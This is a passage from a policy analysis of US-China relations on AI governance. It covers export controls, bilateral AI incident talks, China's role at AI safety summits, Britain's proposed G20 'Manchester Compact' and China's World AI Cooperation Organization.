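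It is harder to find evidence that the language changes what governments do. The Netherlands joined the consensus on resolution 78/311 in July 2024, and in September it extended its licensing rules to more of ASML's machines. This is only one case, but the Netherlands matters more to the argument than almost any other country except the United States.

If China's programme were mainly meant to win relief from export controls, its texts would probably use stronger language when Washington adds restrictions. China would probably also withhold cooperation on safety until it got something in return, and its texts would probably contain few requirements for its own developers.

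### Whether the wording follows the controls

| Date | American controls | Chinese text or speech |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | No general rule on AI chips yet | UN resolution on "peaceful uses" of technology |
| October 2022 | First chip rules | |
| November 2022 | | Paper on AI ethics for the UN |
| October 2023 | Rules tightened on the 17th | Initiative launched on the 18th |
| July 2024 | Investment limits proposed ten days before the resolution | UN resolution 78/311 |
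| December 2024 | Rules extended to fast memory | |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Action plan |
| January 2026 | H200 licences become possible | |
| July 2026 | | Xi's speech on national security |
| November 2026 | Rules tightened, including for data centres abroad | |

Xi announced the initiative one day after the October 2023 export controls, but it can't have been a direct reply to them. Officials had planned the Belt and Road forum in Beijing where he announced it for months, and a government needs more than a day to negotiate its position on AI. The initiative is better read as a reply to the first rules, which were by then a year old. The ethics paper supports this reading, because in it the Chinese government objected to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' technology only a month after those first rules came out.

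After that, the language of the texts tracks US export controls less closely. Xi used the most pointed language in July 2026, six months after Washington had made it possible to license a far better chip. The action plan came out less than two weeks after the United States said it would let Nvidia sell the H20 again, which might explain its mild tone. But the date and the audience explain it just as well, because China presents something at its Shanghai AI conference every July.

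China used trade measures when it wanted to respond quickly to a new export control. In December 2024, the day after the United States issued new rules on memory chips, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the country. These metals are used in chips and military equipment, and the ban drew immediate attention from American companies, which a UN resolution would not have done.

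China's complaint about export controls predates the US chip rules. In December 2021 China won a UN General Assembly vote on a resolution about the peaceful uses of technology. The resolution expressed concern at "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries, and most Western governments voted against it. At the time, the United States had blacklisted Huawei and several Chinese AI companies but had no general rule on AI chips.

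The critics are right about what the sentences refer to. Opposition to export restrictions was already a standing Chinese position, and the drafters extended it to AI. The dates don't support the larger claim that China built its governance programme to get chips, because the programme's schedule did not change when the controls were tightened or loosened.

### The Geneva talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the only round of formal government talks on AI during the Biden administration. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology restrictions. At the meeting, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement, and the second round that American officials wanted did not take place before Biden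 left office.

Taken alone, this looks like what the critics would predict, since China took part, complained about chips, got nothing and lost interest. Yet on 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States offered no relief on chips in exchange, and it added the memory controls two weeks later. The agreement was only a sentence in each government's account of the meeting, so China gave up little by making it. But a government that was withholding all cooperation on AI safety to win concessions would presumably have withheld this agreement too.

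China sometimes suspends security talks to punish the United States. In July 2024 it broke off discussions on nuclear arms control, openly citing American arms sales to Taiwan as the reason. It has not publicly suspended AI talks in response to US chip export controls.

### The talks of 2026

The later talks are a better test, because the Americans ruled out discussing chips beforehand and China had a new grievance, the distillation advisory of 8 September. On 20 September, Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Greer said the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

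China did not respond to the proposal at first. Stanciuc reported the next day that China's official account of the meeting listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the proposal. That would have been a good moment for China to say what it wanted in return.

China agreed in less than a week. On 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two sides would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up "a communication channel for AI-related incidents". The White House and Chinese versions of the agreement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are almost identical. The main difference is that the White House version uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version uses "AI". Neither version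 contains anything about chips. Two days later, China described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

China had a reason unrelated to chips for wanting the channel. CNN reported on 18 September that an American military analyst had used an AI chatbot earlier in the year to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks, suggests that this near miss prompted the agreement. It bases this on the order of the dates, and neither government has confirmed a connection. The Pentagon declined to comment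 on the story, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes fresh friction over the restrictions, but the meeting went ahead. Xi could have dropped AI from the agenda, but he and Trump agreed on "minimum guardrails" for it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

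This is the best available evidence against the idea that China trades safety for chips. China Daily's editorial a week before the summit is a fair summary of the official attitude. It made complaints but said cooperation should come first.

This may not mean much, since holding talks takes little effort and the agreements so far commit China to very little. The AI dialogue is also part of the trade negotiations, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same few people are negotiating tariffs, farm goods and an extension of the trade truce to January 2027, so China may be seeking concessions elsewhere in the negotiations in return. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked both sides to "address each other's concerns" on trade, which could easily include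 chips.

The incident channel was also largely undefined when the two governments announced it. Huxiu reports that they had not settled who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, and that China had not said which office would answer a call. The commentary expects China to resist any definition that one side sets alone. If China later refuses to report an incident because of a dispute over chips, the critics will have an example, which they now lack. Failure to report for another reason, such as embarrassment, would also be a problem but wouldn't support this argument.

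In September, the American government was publicly the more reluctant of the two. On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China felt the same way. A few hours later, Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg points out that this let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. This was good public relations for Beijing and did not depend on getting any chips.

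### What China asks of its own developers

If a government cared only about chips, its texts would mostly set obligations for other countries and leave its own companies free. China's texts do put few firm duties on developers. The 2023 initiative calls on developers to make their systems more explainable and predictable, and it supports risk-based testing, but it sets no deadlines and provides for no inspectors. The 2024 resolution is almost entirely about helping poorer countries.

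The same is true of nearly every international text on AI, which weakens the test. The US-sponsored UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024 leaves developers just as free. Governments write such documents so that as many states as possible can agree to them, so the duties are usually weak, whatever the sponsor privately wants.

China's position in the bilateral talks may be more revealing, because it has only one partner to satisfy. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account run by China's state broadcaster, set out three directions for the November talks, citing people involved in the negotiations. One was to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control over a model. Another was to settle which incidents each side must report, how fast and in what detail, and what should follow if it doesn't. The third was to give China and other countries a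 full part in the discussion, and the commentary did not list chip controls among the three.

Rules on reporting would apply to DeepSeek and Alibaba as well as OpenAI. A state media account can't commit the Chinese government, and the reports from Shenzhen do not mention deadlines or penalties. But publishing such an account would be odd if the aim were to keep Chinese developers free of duties. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese business publication Caixin on 24 November that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had already said he expected the two sides to share their methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

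China regulates its AI companies more heavily than the United States regulates its own. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. These rules cost companies money and delay products in an industry the government badly wants to succeed. But much of the effort goes into keeping models politically obedient. The rules therefore refute the charge that China wants regulation only for others, but they are weak evidence that it cares about the dangers on Western lists of AI risks.

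### Complaints from countries that are not China

Some of China's language on export controls appeals to countries that have their own objections to US controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a rule that would have let eighteen close allies buy AI chips freely, let China and a few other countries buy almost none, and limited how many everyone else could have. The limits would have applied to well over a hundred countries, including India, Brazil, Switzerland and Poland. The European Commission objected because only some EU members were on the list of close allies. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

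Polish or Indian officials could resent that rule without any prompting from a Chinese text. Poorer countries, which gave China much of its majority in the 2021 vote, have made similar complaints about controls on nuclear and chemical technology for decades. Such complaints can be exaggerated, since most of the countries that want AI in hospitals and schools are held back more by shortages of money, electricity and trained people than by American licences. Still, a government that dismisses the wording as Chinese propaganda will have trouble explaining why the Polish government agreed with part of it.

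A proposal can be sound even if the people making it stand to gain, and Chinese officials aren't the only ones with interests at stake. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council in September 2026 for shared rules on powerful AI. Roytburg notes that the kind of rules they want, with extensive testing and verification, would be easiest for a few rich companies to meet. That is a reason to read their proposals carefully, but it doesn't make it a bad idea to ban the use of AI for biological weapons, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested among other things.

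### What signing the texts commits a government to

The United States co-sponsored the non-binding resolution 78/311 and still tightened its chip controls five months later. A government worried about a particular phrase can join the consensus and state in an explanation of position that it does not read the phrase as affecting its export controls. This takes a diplomat a few minutes and addresses most of the risk that exporters or Chinese officials will quote the text later.

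Trade law would be a more serious route to relief, and China tried it in December 2022, when it filed a complaint against the chip controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States replied that national security was not a matter for the WTO to judge. WTO rules let a member take certain actions that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security, and governments disagree about how far a panel may question that judgment. Xi's objection to overstretching national security is aimed at this kind of exception.

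If many states came to share Xi's view, they might eventually write a narrower exception into a trade agreement, where the wording would have real consequences. That is a long way off. The WTO's appeals body has not functioned since 2019, so the loser of a case can block the result by appealing. For now, one phrase about discrimination is a weak reason to refuse a whole resolution, though there is a fairly good case for watching how that phrase develops in binding trade agreements. WAICO's founding agreement is a treaty, so it needs a closer reading than a resolution does.

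### China's own controls

China's position would be more persuasive if China did not restrict exports itself. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking machines. The rules also covered some goods made outside China with Chinese materials. Officials would review exports case by case if they were for making the most advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses. China suspended these rules a month later as part of a trade truce with the United States. In October 2026 it proposed new export controls on AI technologies, including some models.

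China's export controls are hard to reconcile with its 2023 initiative, which opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through unilateral measures. Chinese officials defend the controls as lawful protection of national security and as a way to stop the spread of weapons, and American officials defend theirs the same way. Chinese officials can fairly add that the United States restricted chips first and that several Chinese measures were responses. That justifies retaliation, but it doesn't explain why requiring a licence for rare earth exports is a legitimate use of national security when China does it, while requiring one for chip exports overstretches the concept when the United States does.

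The inconsistency supports the critics' view of China's motives. China objects to being the target of export controls but has no general objection to using them. The inconsistency also makes the wording less useful to China, since any government that loses access to Chinese rare earths, or to the next version of a Chinese model, can cite the initiative against Beijing.

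## Disputes over inviting China to AI summits

The United States can restrict chip sales to China without China's consent, but an international agreement on AI risks covers Chinese developers only if China joins it. This was roughly why Britain invited China to the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Several senior Conservatives objected to the invitation. By 2025 the US government was rejecting global AI governance, whether or not China took part.

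### The invitation to Bletchley Park

James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, confirmed the invitation in September 2023. He argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading AI countries. His announcement came days after newspapers revealed that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for China. The researcher denied it, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025.

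Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, was among the opponents. China had sanctioned him in 2021 after he criticised its treatment of the Uyghurs, and he wanted ministers to call the country a threat. Liz Truss, who had been prime minister in 2022, wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, asking him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that the Chinese government sees AI as a means of state control and so did not share the other guests' aims. According to the South China Morning Post, she also wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed to" at such a summit.

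Sunak replied a week before the summit in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (UK government, 2023). He warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that, in the most extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it. He argued that no serious strategy for these risks was possible without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. A model that helps terrorists make a weapon is dangerous to Britain wherever its developer is based. The argument is stronger now than in 2023 because Chinese models are much closer to the best American ones.

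Truss's doubts were a good reason not to rely on Chinese promises, but the summit didn't require anyone to. According to Quartz, binding regulation was not one of the summit's goals. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* predicted first steps but no new international regulatory framework. The South China Morning Post article conceded that Truss might well be right about Chinese compliance, but defended the invitation as an attempt to build consensus on the risks.

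The spying allegation was a stronger reason to vet the Chinese delegation and control what it saw than to exclude China. Governments that spy on each other often negotiate, even over nuclear weapons.

### What China attended and what it signed

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, to the summit. Chinese officials attended on both days, but the British hosts did not invite them to a public meeting on AI's safety and security risks. In his speech, Wu called for sharing AI knowledge and for open-source access to the technology, which was already Chinese policy.

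China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration warns that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. The signatories agreed to identify shared risks and develop policies to deal with them. The declaration contains no deadlines or penalties, so China and the other signatories gave up little by signing it.

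The more practical agreements did not include China. Leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, promised governments deeper access to their models. A smaller group of mostly allied governments joined a plan to test models before their release, which was covered in LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models*. Britain and the United States also made agreements on shared safety standards, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023).

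Britain let China into the general discussion but kept it out of the work most likely to involve sensitive information. This addressed most of the security concern with few drawbacks. But because China was not part of the testing agreement, the agreement did nothing to open Chinese models to inspection, even though the dangers of those models were much of the reason for inviting China.

The evidence is mixed on whether the invitation led to further cooperation. Chinese officials attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. At the same summit, the Beijing company Zhipu, along with OpenAI, Google and others, promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. Zhipu does not appear to have met that deadline, which is the kind of result Truss predicted, but neither did the French company Mistral. Calls for engagement continued after Britain's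 change of government. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) urged the new foreign secretary, David Lammy, to raise AI with Beijing during his visit that October.

### Vance's warning in Paris

The Paris summit of February 2025 was larger and focused less on safety. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* observed that enthusiasm for significant regulation seemed to have waned. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. He criticised European regulation and warned governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes. He did not name China, but his examples, surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, left little doubt that he meant it.

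Vance largely repeated the familiar argument about dependence on suppliers, with more emphasis on subsidies. He argued that authoritarian governments subsidize their technology exports and that buyers later find it hard to switch suppliers. He said that accepting such a deal meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" and that these partnerships are never worthwhile in the long run.

Britain's experience with Huawei partly supports him. Ministers estimated in 2020 that their restrictions on its cheap 5G equipment would cost up to £2 billion and delay the new networks by two to three years. But the cost came from Britain's own decision rather than from anything China was known to have done with the equipment. "Never" is also too strong. Many African countries got mobile internet years earlier because Huawei built the networks and Chinese banks lent the money.

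Vance's argument is about what governments buy. A government could accept this argument, buy no Chinese cameras or routers, and still discuss weapons risks with Chinese officials. China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, attended the same summit, and his presence did not make any country more dependent on Chinese equipment.

The summit ended with a statement calling for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe, among other things. About 60 countries and organisations signed it, including China, France, India, Japan, Canada and the European Union, but the United States and Britain did not. A British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions of national security. Britain's objection can't have been to signing alongside China, as it had done so fifteen months earlier.

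### The American rejection of global governance

Michael Kratsios went beyond Vance's warning and rejected global AI governance, a position he repeated at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, he had also dismissed concerns about social equity, climate and "so-called existential risk" as ideological.

The shift had begun earlier. In *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, Mok (2025) points out that the word "governance" hardly appears in the US strategy of July 2025, and that the Trump administration, unlike Biden's, had not expressed support for the multistakeholder model that the US had long backed.

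The American record at the summits does not suggest that China's signature decides the matter:

| Summit | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

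More than 80 countries supported the New Delhi declaration, which came out shortly after Kratsios's speech. It was voluntary, which may be why Washington could accept it. The administration evidently objects to central control more than to joint statements in general. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies that includes the United States, adopted commitments on children's safety online, including on age-appropriate AI systems.

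Because the US government rejects global governance of AI, it has little need for the security objection. If no international body should govern AI, it makes no difference whether China hosts one or how many posts China holds in it. American officials could still argue, as a fallback, that if such bodies are going to exist anyway, China should not run them. The 2025 strategy, which includes a section on countering Chinese influence, can be read this way.

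One version of Truss's argument connects the two positions. If China signed global rules and then ignored them while American companies obeyed, the rules would restrain only the American side. This is a fair objection to binding limits that nobody can check. An obvious remedy is to negotiate ways of checking compliance before accepting limits, which would require talks with China.

The United States' wider rejection of global AI governance makes the security objection less persuasive to other governments. Officials in countries such as Kenya or Indonesia who are told that Chinese-led governance is dangerous will want an alternative to join, and a country that opposes global governance altogether has less to offer them. Mok argues that China wants to fill the space the Americans have left. When all 193 UN members were invited to Geneva in July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance,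 the United States took part only at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption and economic growth. Governments had ranked help with skills and infrastructure first in the consultations, and China's offer centres on the same help.

Washington has been building its own groups, and in September 2026 it agreed to a bilateral channel with China on AI incidents. The administration therefore accepts the main premise of Sunak's reply, that some AI risks require talking to China, but it prefers to do so without an international body. A week before the agreement, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down but that they still had plenty to talk about. In September, President Trump also posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Gold (2026), in *White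 House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, described the White House and its allies as isolated in opposing government ground rules for AI.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain is now trying again with a larger aim. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI for the G20 to sign at its November 2027 summit. The G20, a group of large economies, includes China and the United States, and Britain holds its presidency in 2027. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. He cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which thought, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

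The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Disclosure.** Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks.** Outside experts can examine whether developers are managing the risks.
- **Benefit.** AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

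The announcement does not mention China, but Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain must have both the United States and China on board. Burnham seems to agree. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, summarizing a report in *The Economist*, says in *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026) that Britain hopes to mediate between the two countries and that Burnham admitted it would be hard to design controls both would accept.

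China has not publicly committed to the compact, but its officials' statements suggest where it might agree. In September a foreign ministry spokesperson called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). The spokesperson also repeated China's view that the UN should be the main channel. China could sign a G20 text without abandoning that view, but it may insist that any lasting arrangement belong to the UN.

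Britain's position as a mediator is also awkward. In September Burnham offered Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026), and in the same week he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, *'Rise to this moment'*, 2026). In early November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that China was highly likely to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that such claims would damage Britain's credibility in cooperation on AI safety (Global Times, *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims*, 2026). Chinese officials can reasonably doubt that Britain is neutral, but a mediator that ignored Chinese hacking would have trouble keeping support at home.

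The third aim will probably be the hardest for China. Its government would have to let outsiders examine how companies such as DeepSeek manage risks, and it may suspect a British institute of sharing what it learns with British intelligence. Open-weight models make part of the work easier because the institute can test them without needing access to the developer's offices, as it did with Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. It could not use such tests to learn about models that a company uses only internally, or about accidents before a release.

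The United States may be just as difficult to persuade. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's warning with Trump's priority of winning the AI race against China. If either country refuses, Britain could still seek an agreement among willing countries. Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a Politico analysis, calls this a "coalition of the willing". Such an agreement would be easier to negotiate, but without China or the United States it would leave out most of the leading developers.

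### Taking part and leading

A country that takes part in a summit can speak, object and sign, while one that leads can also choose the subjects, write the first draft, invite the guests and perhaps appoint the staff who carry out the agreement. Truss's argument that China sees AI as a means of state control is a better reason to keep China from leading than to keep it from taking part. If China ran the process, it could exclude rights groups or leave surveillance off the agenda. Britain made those choices at Bletchley, and China had to decide whether it could accept the result.

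Taking part still gives a country some power. The G20 works by consensus, so China can weaken or block a passage it dislikes, as can the United States. Britain could not prevent this by refusing China an invitation, since China is a member and will be in Manchester by right. Excluding China would mean holding the talks outside the G20, but Chan and Alden, of LSE IDEAS, a think tank at the London School of Economics, warn that competing G7-led and China-led regimes could split standards and disrupt the AI industry's supply chains.

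Britain can still decide how much to share. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Britain can safely give China a general method for testing whether people can shut a model down, which would be useful if Chinese developers adopted it. It would be unsafe to give China detailed results showing how to make a model attack a power grid, and Britain would have good reason to restrict those to close allies, as it did with the testing agreement at Bletchley.

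## The World AI Cooperation Organization

As host of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), China has advantages like those Britain had at Bletchley Park, where it decided who came and what they discussed. The Chinese government proposed the organisation, based it in Shanghai and was the first to ratify its founding agreement. By August 2026, the US State Department had drafted a letter warning partner countries against joining groups like it. Official accounts of the agreement omit how members will vote and who will fund the organisation, and much of the security case against Chinese leadership depends on those rules.

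### From Li Qiang's proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before the next conference opened. Российская газета's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026) lists all 29. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

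| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
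| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

The total had reached 38 within about a month of the founding, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. It was still 38 on 9 November, when Xinhua reported that China would welcome more members. The early rush to join therefore seems to have ended, unless the total leaves out newer members because they no longer count as founders.

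None of the 37 states in the table belongs to the EU or the G7. Many are authoritarian, but Brazil, South Africa and Senegal are democracies.

A state that signs a treaty is usually not bound by it until it ratifies or accepts it. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported that China was the first country to do so. Russia's government had followed by 18 November. Its prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, signed the decree and told the foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti. China and Russia appear to be the only members that have ratified or accepted the agreement.

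WAICO is still at an early stage. The Next Web reported in August that WAICO had set up a secretariat in Shanghai, but in November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson was still talking about getting the organisation up and running.

### What the agreement contains

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", as Xinhua reported. WAICO is outside the UN system, although the agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter. China has often said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, so founding a separate organisation is a little awkward. Chinese officials answer that WAICO will support the UN's work.

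The state broadcaster CCTV reported that the agreement covers the organisation's functions, structure, decision-making and membership, among other subjects, but did not describe the rules themselves. China's legislature published a one-sentence decision, carried by Xinhua, that does not reproduce the agreement's text. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Slovak think tank CEIAS, noted in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (CEIAS, 2026) that little was known about how WAICO would work or who would fund it.

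Another organisation's treaty shows the kind of details that are missing. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the Global Green Growth Institute*, which governs a body based in Seoul, defines a "contributing member" as one that has given at least $15 million in core funding over three years, or $10 million over the first two. Its assembly or council can take a decision only when more than half its members are present. Such rules show a prospective member what it would get for its money and how few countries could take a decision.

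Outsiders should eventually be able to read WAICO's agreement too. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires UN members to register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them. Registration normally happens after a treaty takes effect, but a government deciding whether to join needs the text earlier.

The evidence on technical standards is thin. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a grouping of communications authorities in former Soviet countries, lists "harmonizing technical standards" among WAICO's main functions, along with making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. Harmonising could mean encouraging members to adopt existing ISO and IEC standards, which would be fairly harmless, or writing separate standards in a body where no American, European or Japanese engineer has a vote. Separate standards would give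 Chinese drafts an easier route than they have at SC 42.

Public descriptions of WAICO don't suggest that it could force a member to adopt a standard. CCTV said that joining would not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or put "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. This assurance makes WAICO less threatening as a rule-maker, but also less likely to restrain Chinese developers or governments that misuse AI.

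### What members hope to get

Xi Jinping announced most of the practical offers at the Shanghai conference on 17 July. Caixin Global reported that China will provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over the next five years. China also plans cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, and will bring its "Mazu" weather-warning system to 30 countries.

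The training offer of about 1,000 places a year is modest when divided among countries. Even if every place went to WAICO's other 37 members, each would get an average of about 27. That could make a difference to a small ministry with two or three AI specialists, but it is unlikely to change how a country the size of Indonesia governs AI, though a few well-placed officials can have disproportionate influence.

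It is also unclear whether a country has to join WAICO to benefit. Xi offered the training places to developing countries in general, and many of the regional groups include non-members. Thailand is not among the 37 named members, but its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the conference and welcomed China's participation in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence on cross-border crime. If most of the benefits are available without membership, a government can accept the training and decide on the treaty after it has read the rules.

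Some members want more than courses. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. China can fairly easily provide open-weight models, but providing computing power is harder because its own companies are short of advanced chips. Russia's aim is more commercial. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said membership would help promote Russian technology in foreign markets, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. WAICO's plan to match suppliers with customers could therefore help companies from other member countries too, though Chinese companies have much more to sell.

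The United States now offers developing countries less help with AI. In *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (2026), the AI policy researcher Chinasa T. Okolo describes how the United States closed its development agency, USAID, and left other programmes without money or clear plans. AI Connect, a State Department training programme run with the Atlantic Council, had held no events since November 2024. Okolo thinks many developing countries like working with China because it offers predictable funding, respects their sovereignty and stays committed when governments change.

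Okolo warns that Chinese AI infrastructure may come with a governance model that gives ministries the data and control, without independent audits or protection against political surveillance. But telling a government about that risk does not provide it with a data centre or trained staff. Okolo cites a $90 million public investment in Cassava Technologies, an African company that uses Nvidia's technology to build capacity on the continent, as an example of a better American approach.

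Members also want a say in AI governance. The Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily argued in November that developing countries are badly under-represented in it. The complaint is fair, because a few rich countries and companies have made many of the practical agreements on AI safety. WAICO gives its members a seat, but their influence depends on whether they can outvote or block the host.

The best-known supporter outside the membership is António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who attended the signing. He called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative and said that every nation needed a seat at the table, according to Xinhua. His support makes it harder to dismiss WAICO as an attack on the UN. However, he was supporting the inclusion of more countries, and he spoke the day after WAICO was founded, too early to assess how it works. In the same speech he called for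 mutually recognised standards on testing, risks and liability, grounded in international law, but WAICO has not yet shown that it will produce such standards.

### Caster and Blablová on how norms might spread

In the assessments that CEIAS collected, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19 argues that WAICO could do harm without replacing any existing body. He says institutions gain influence by bringing governments together, training officials, setting standards and organising research, which gradually changes what governments regard as good practice. WAICO's members could then promote the Chinese approach in more important organisations.

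Caster uses "the Chinese approach" to mean one that puts cyber sovereignty ahead of international human rights law. On 23 July, a week after the signing, China released a position paper for a UN meeting on cybersecurity. In it, China says that countries should respect each other's digital sovereignty and may choose their own paths in digital technology. In Caster's view, such language in practice means deferring to states that control information.

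Caster's argument does not depend on WAICO being strong enough to displace the UN or ISO. Its weak point is the inference that membership changes how states behave. Several members bought Chinese surveillance or filtering systems before WAICO existed, so their support for state control would not show that the organisation had influenced them. Stronger evidence would be a member that had favoured a role for rights groups in UN talks, such as Senegal or Brazil, dropping that position after working with WAICO. No such case is known, and there has been little time for one. Caster accepts that China still largely aspires to leadership and has not yet achieved it.

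Caster is particularly worried about Serbia, because a European founding member lends the organisation legitimacy. The EU has more leverage over Serbia than over most members because Serbia wants to join the EU. It would first have to adopt EU laws, including the AI Act, which restricts some police uses of facial recognition. If a WAICO course or project encouraged practices that the act forbids, the European Commission could raise them in the accession talks without asking Serbia to leave WAICO.

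So far, WAICO looks to Blablová like a framework for projects that China was already running with individual countries, especially poorer ones. Blablová thinks many people are wrong to treat it mainly as a body that sets norms. It may help China less by writing principles than by bringing it new partners, a standing group of supporters at the UN, and markets for Chinese AI.

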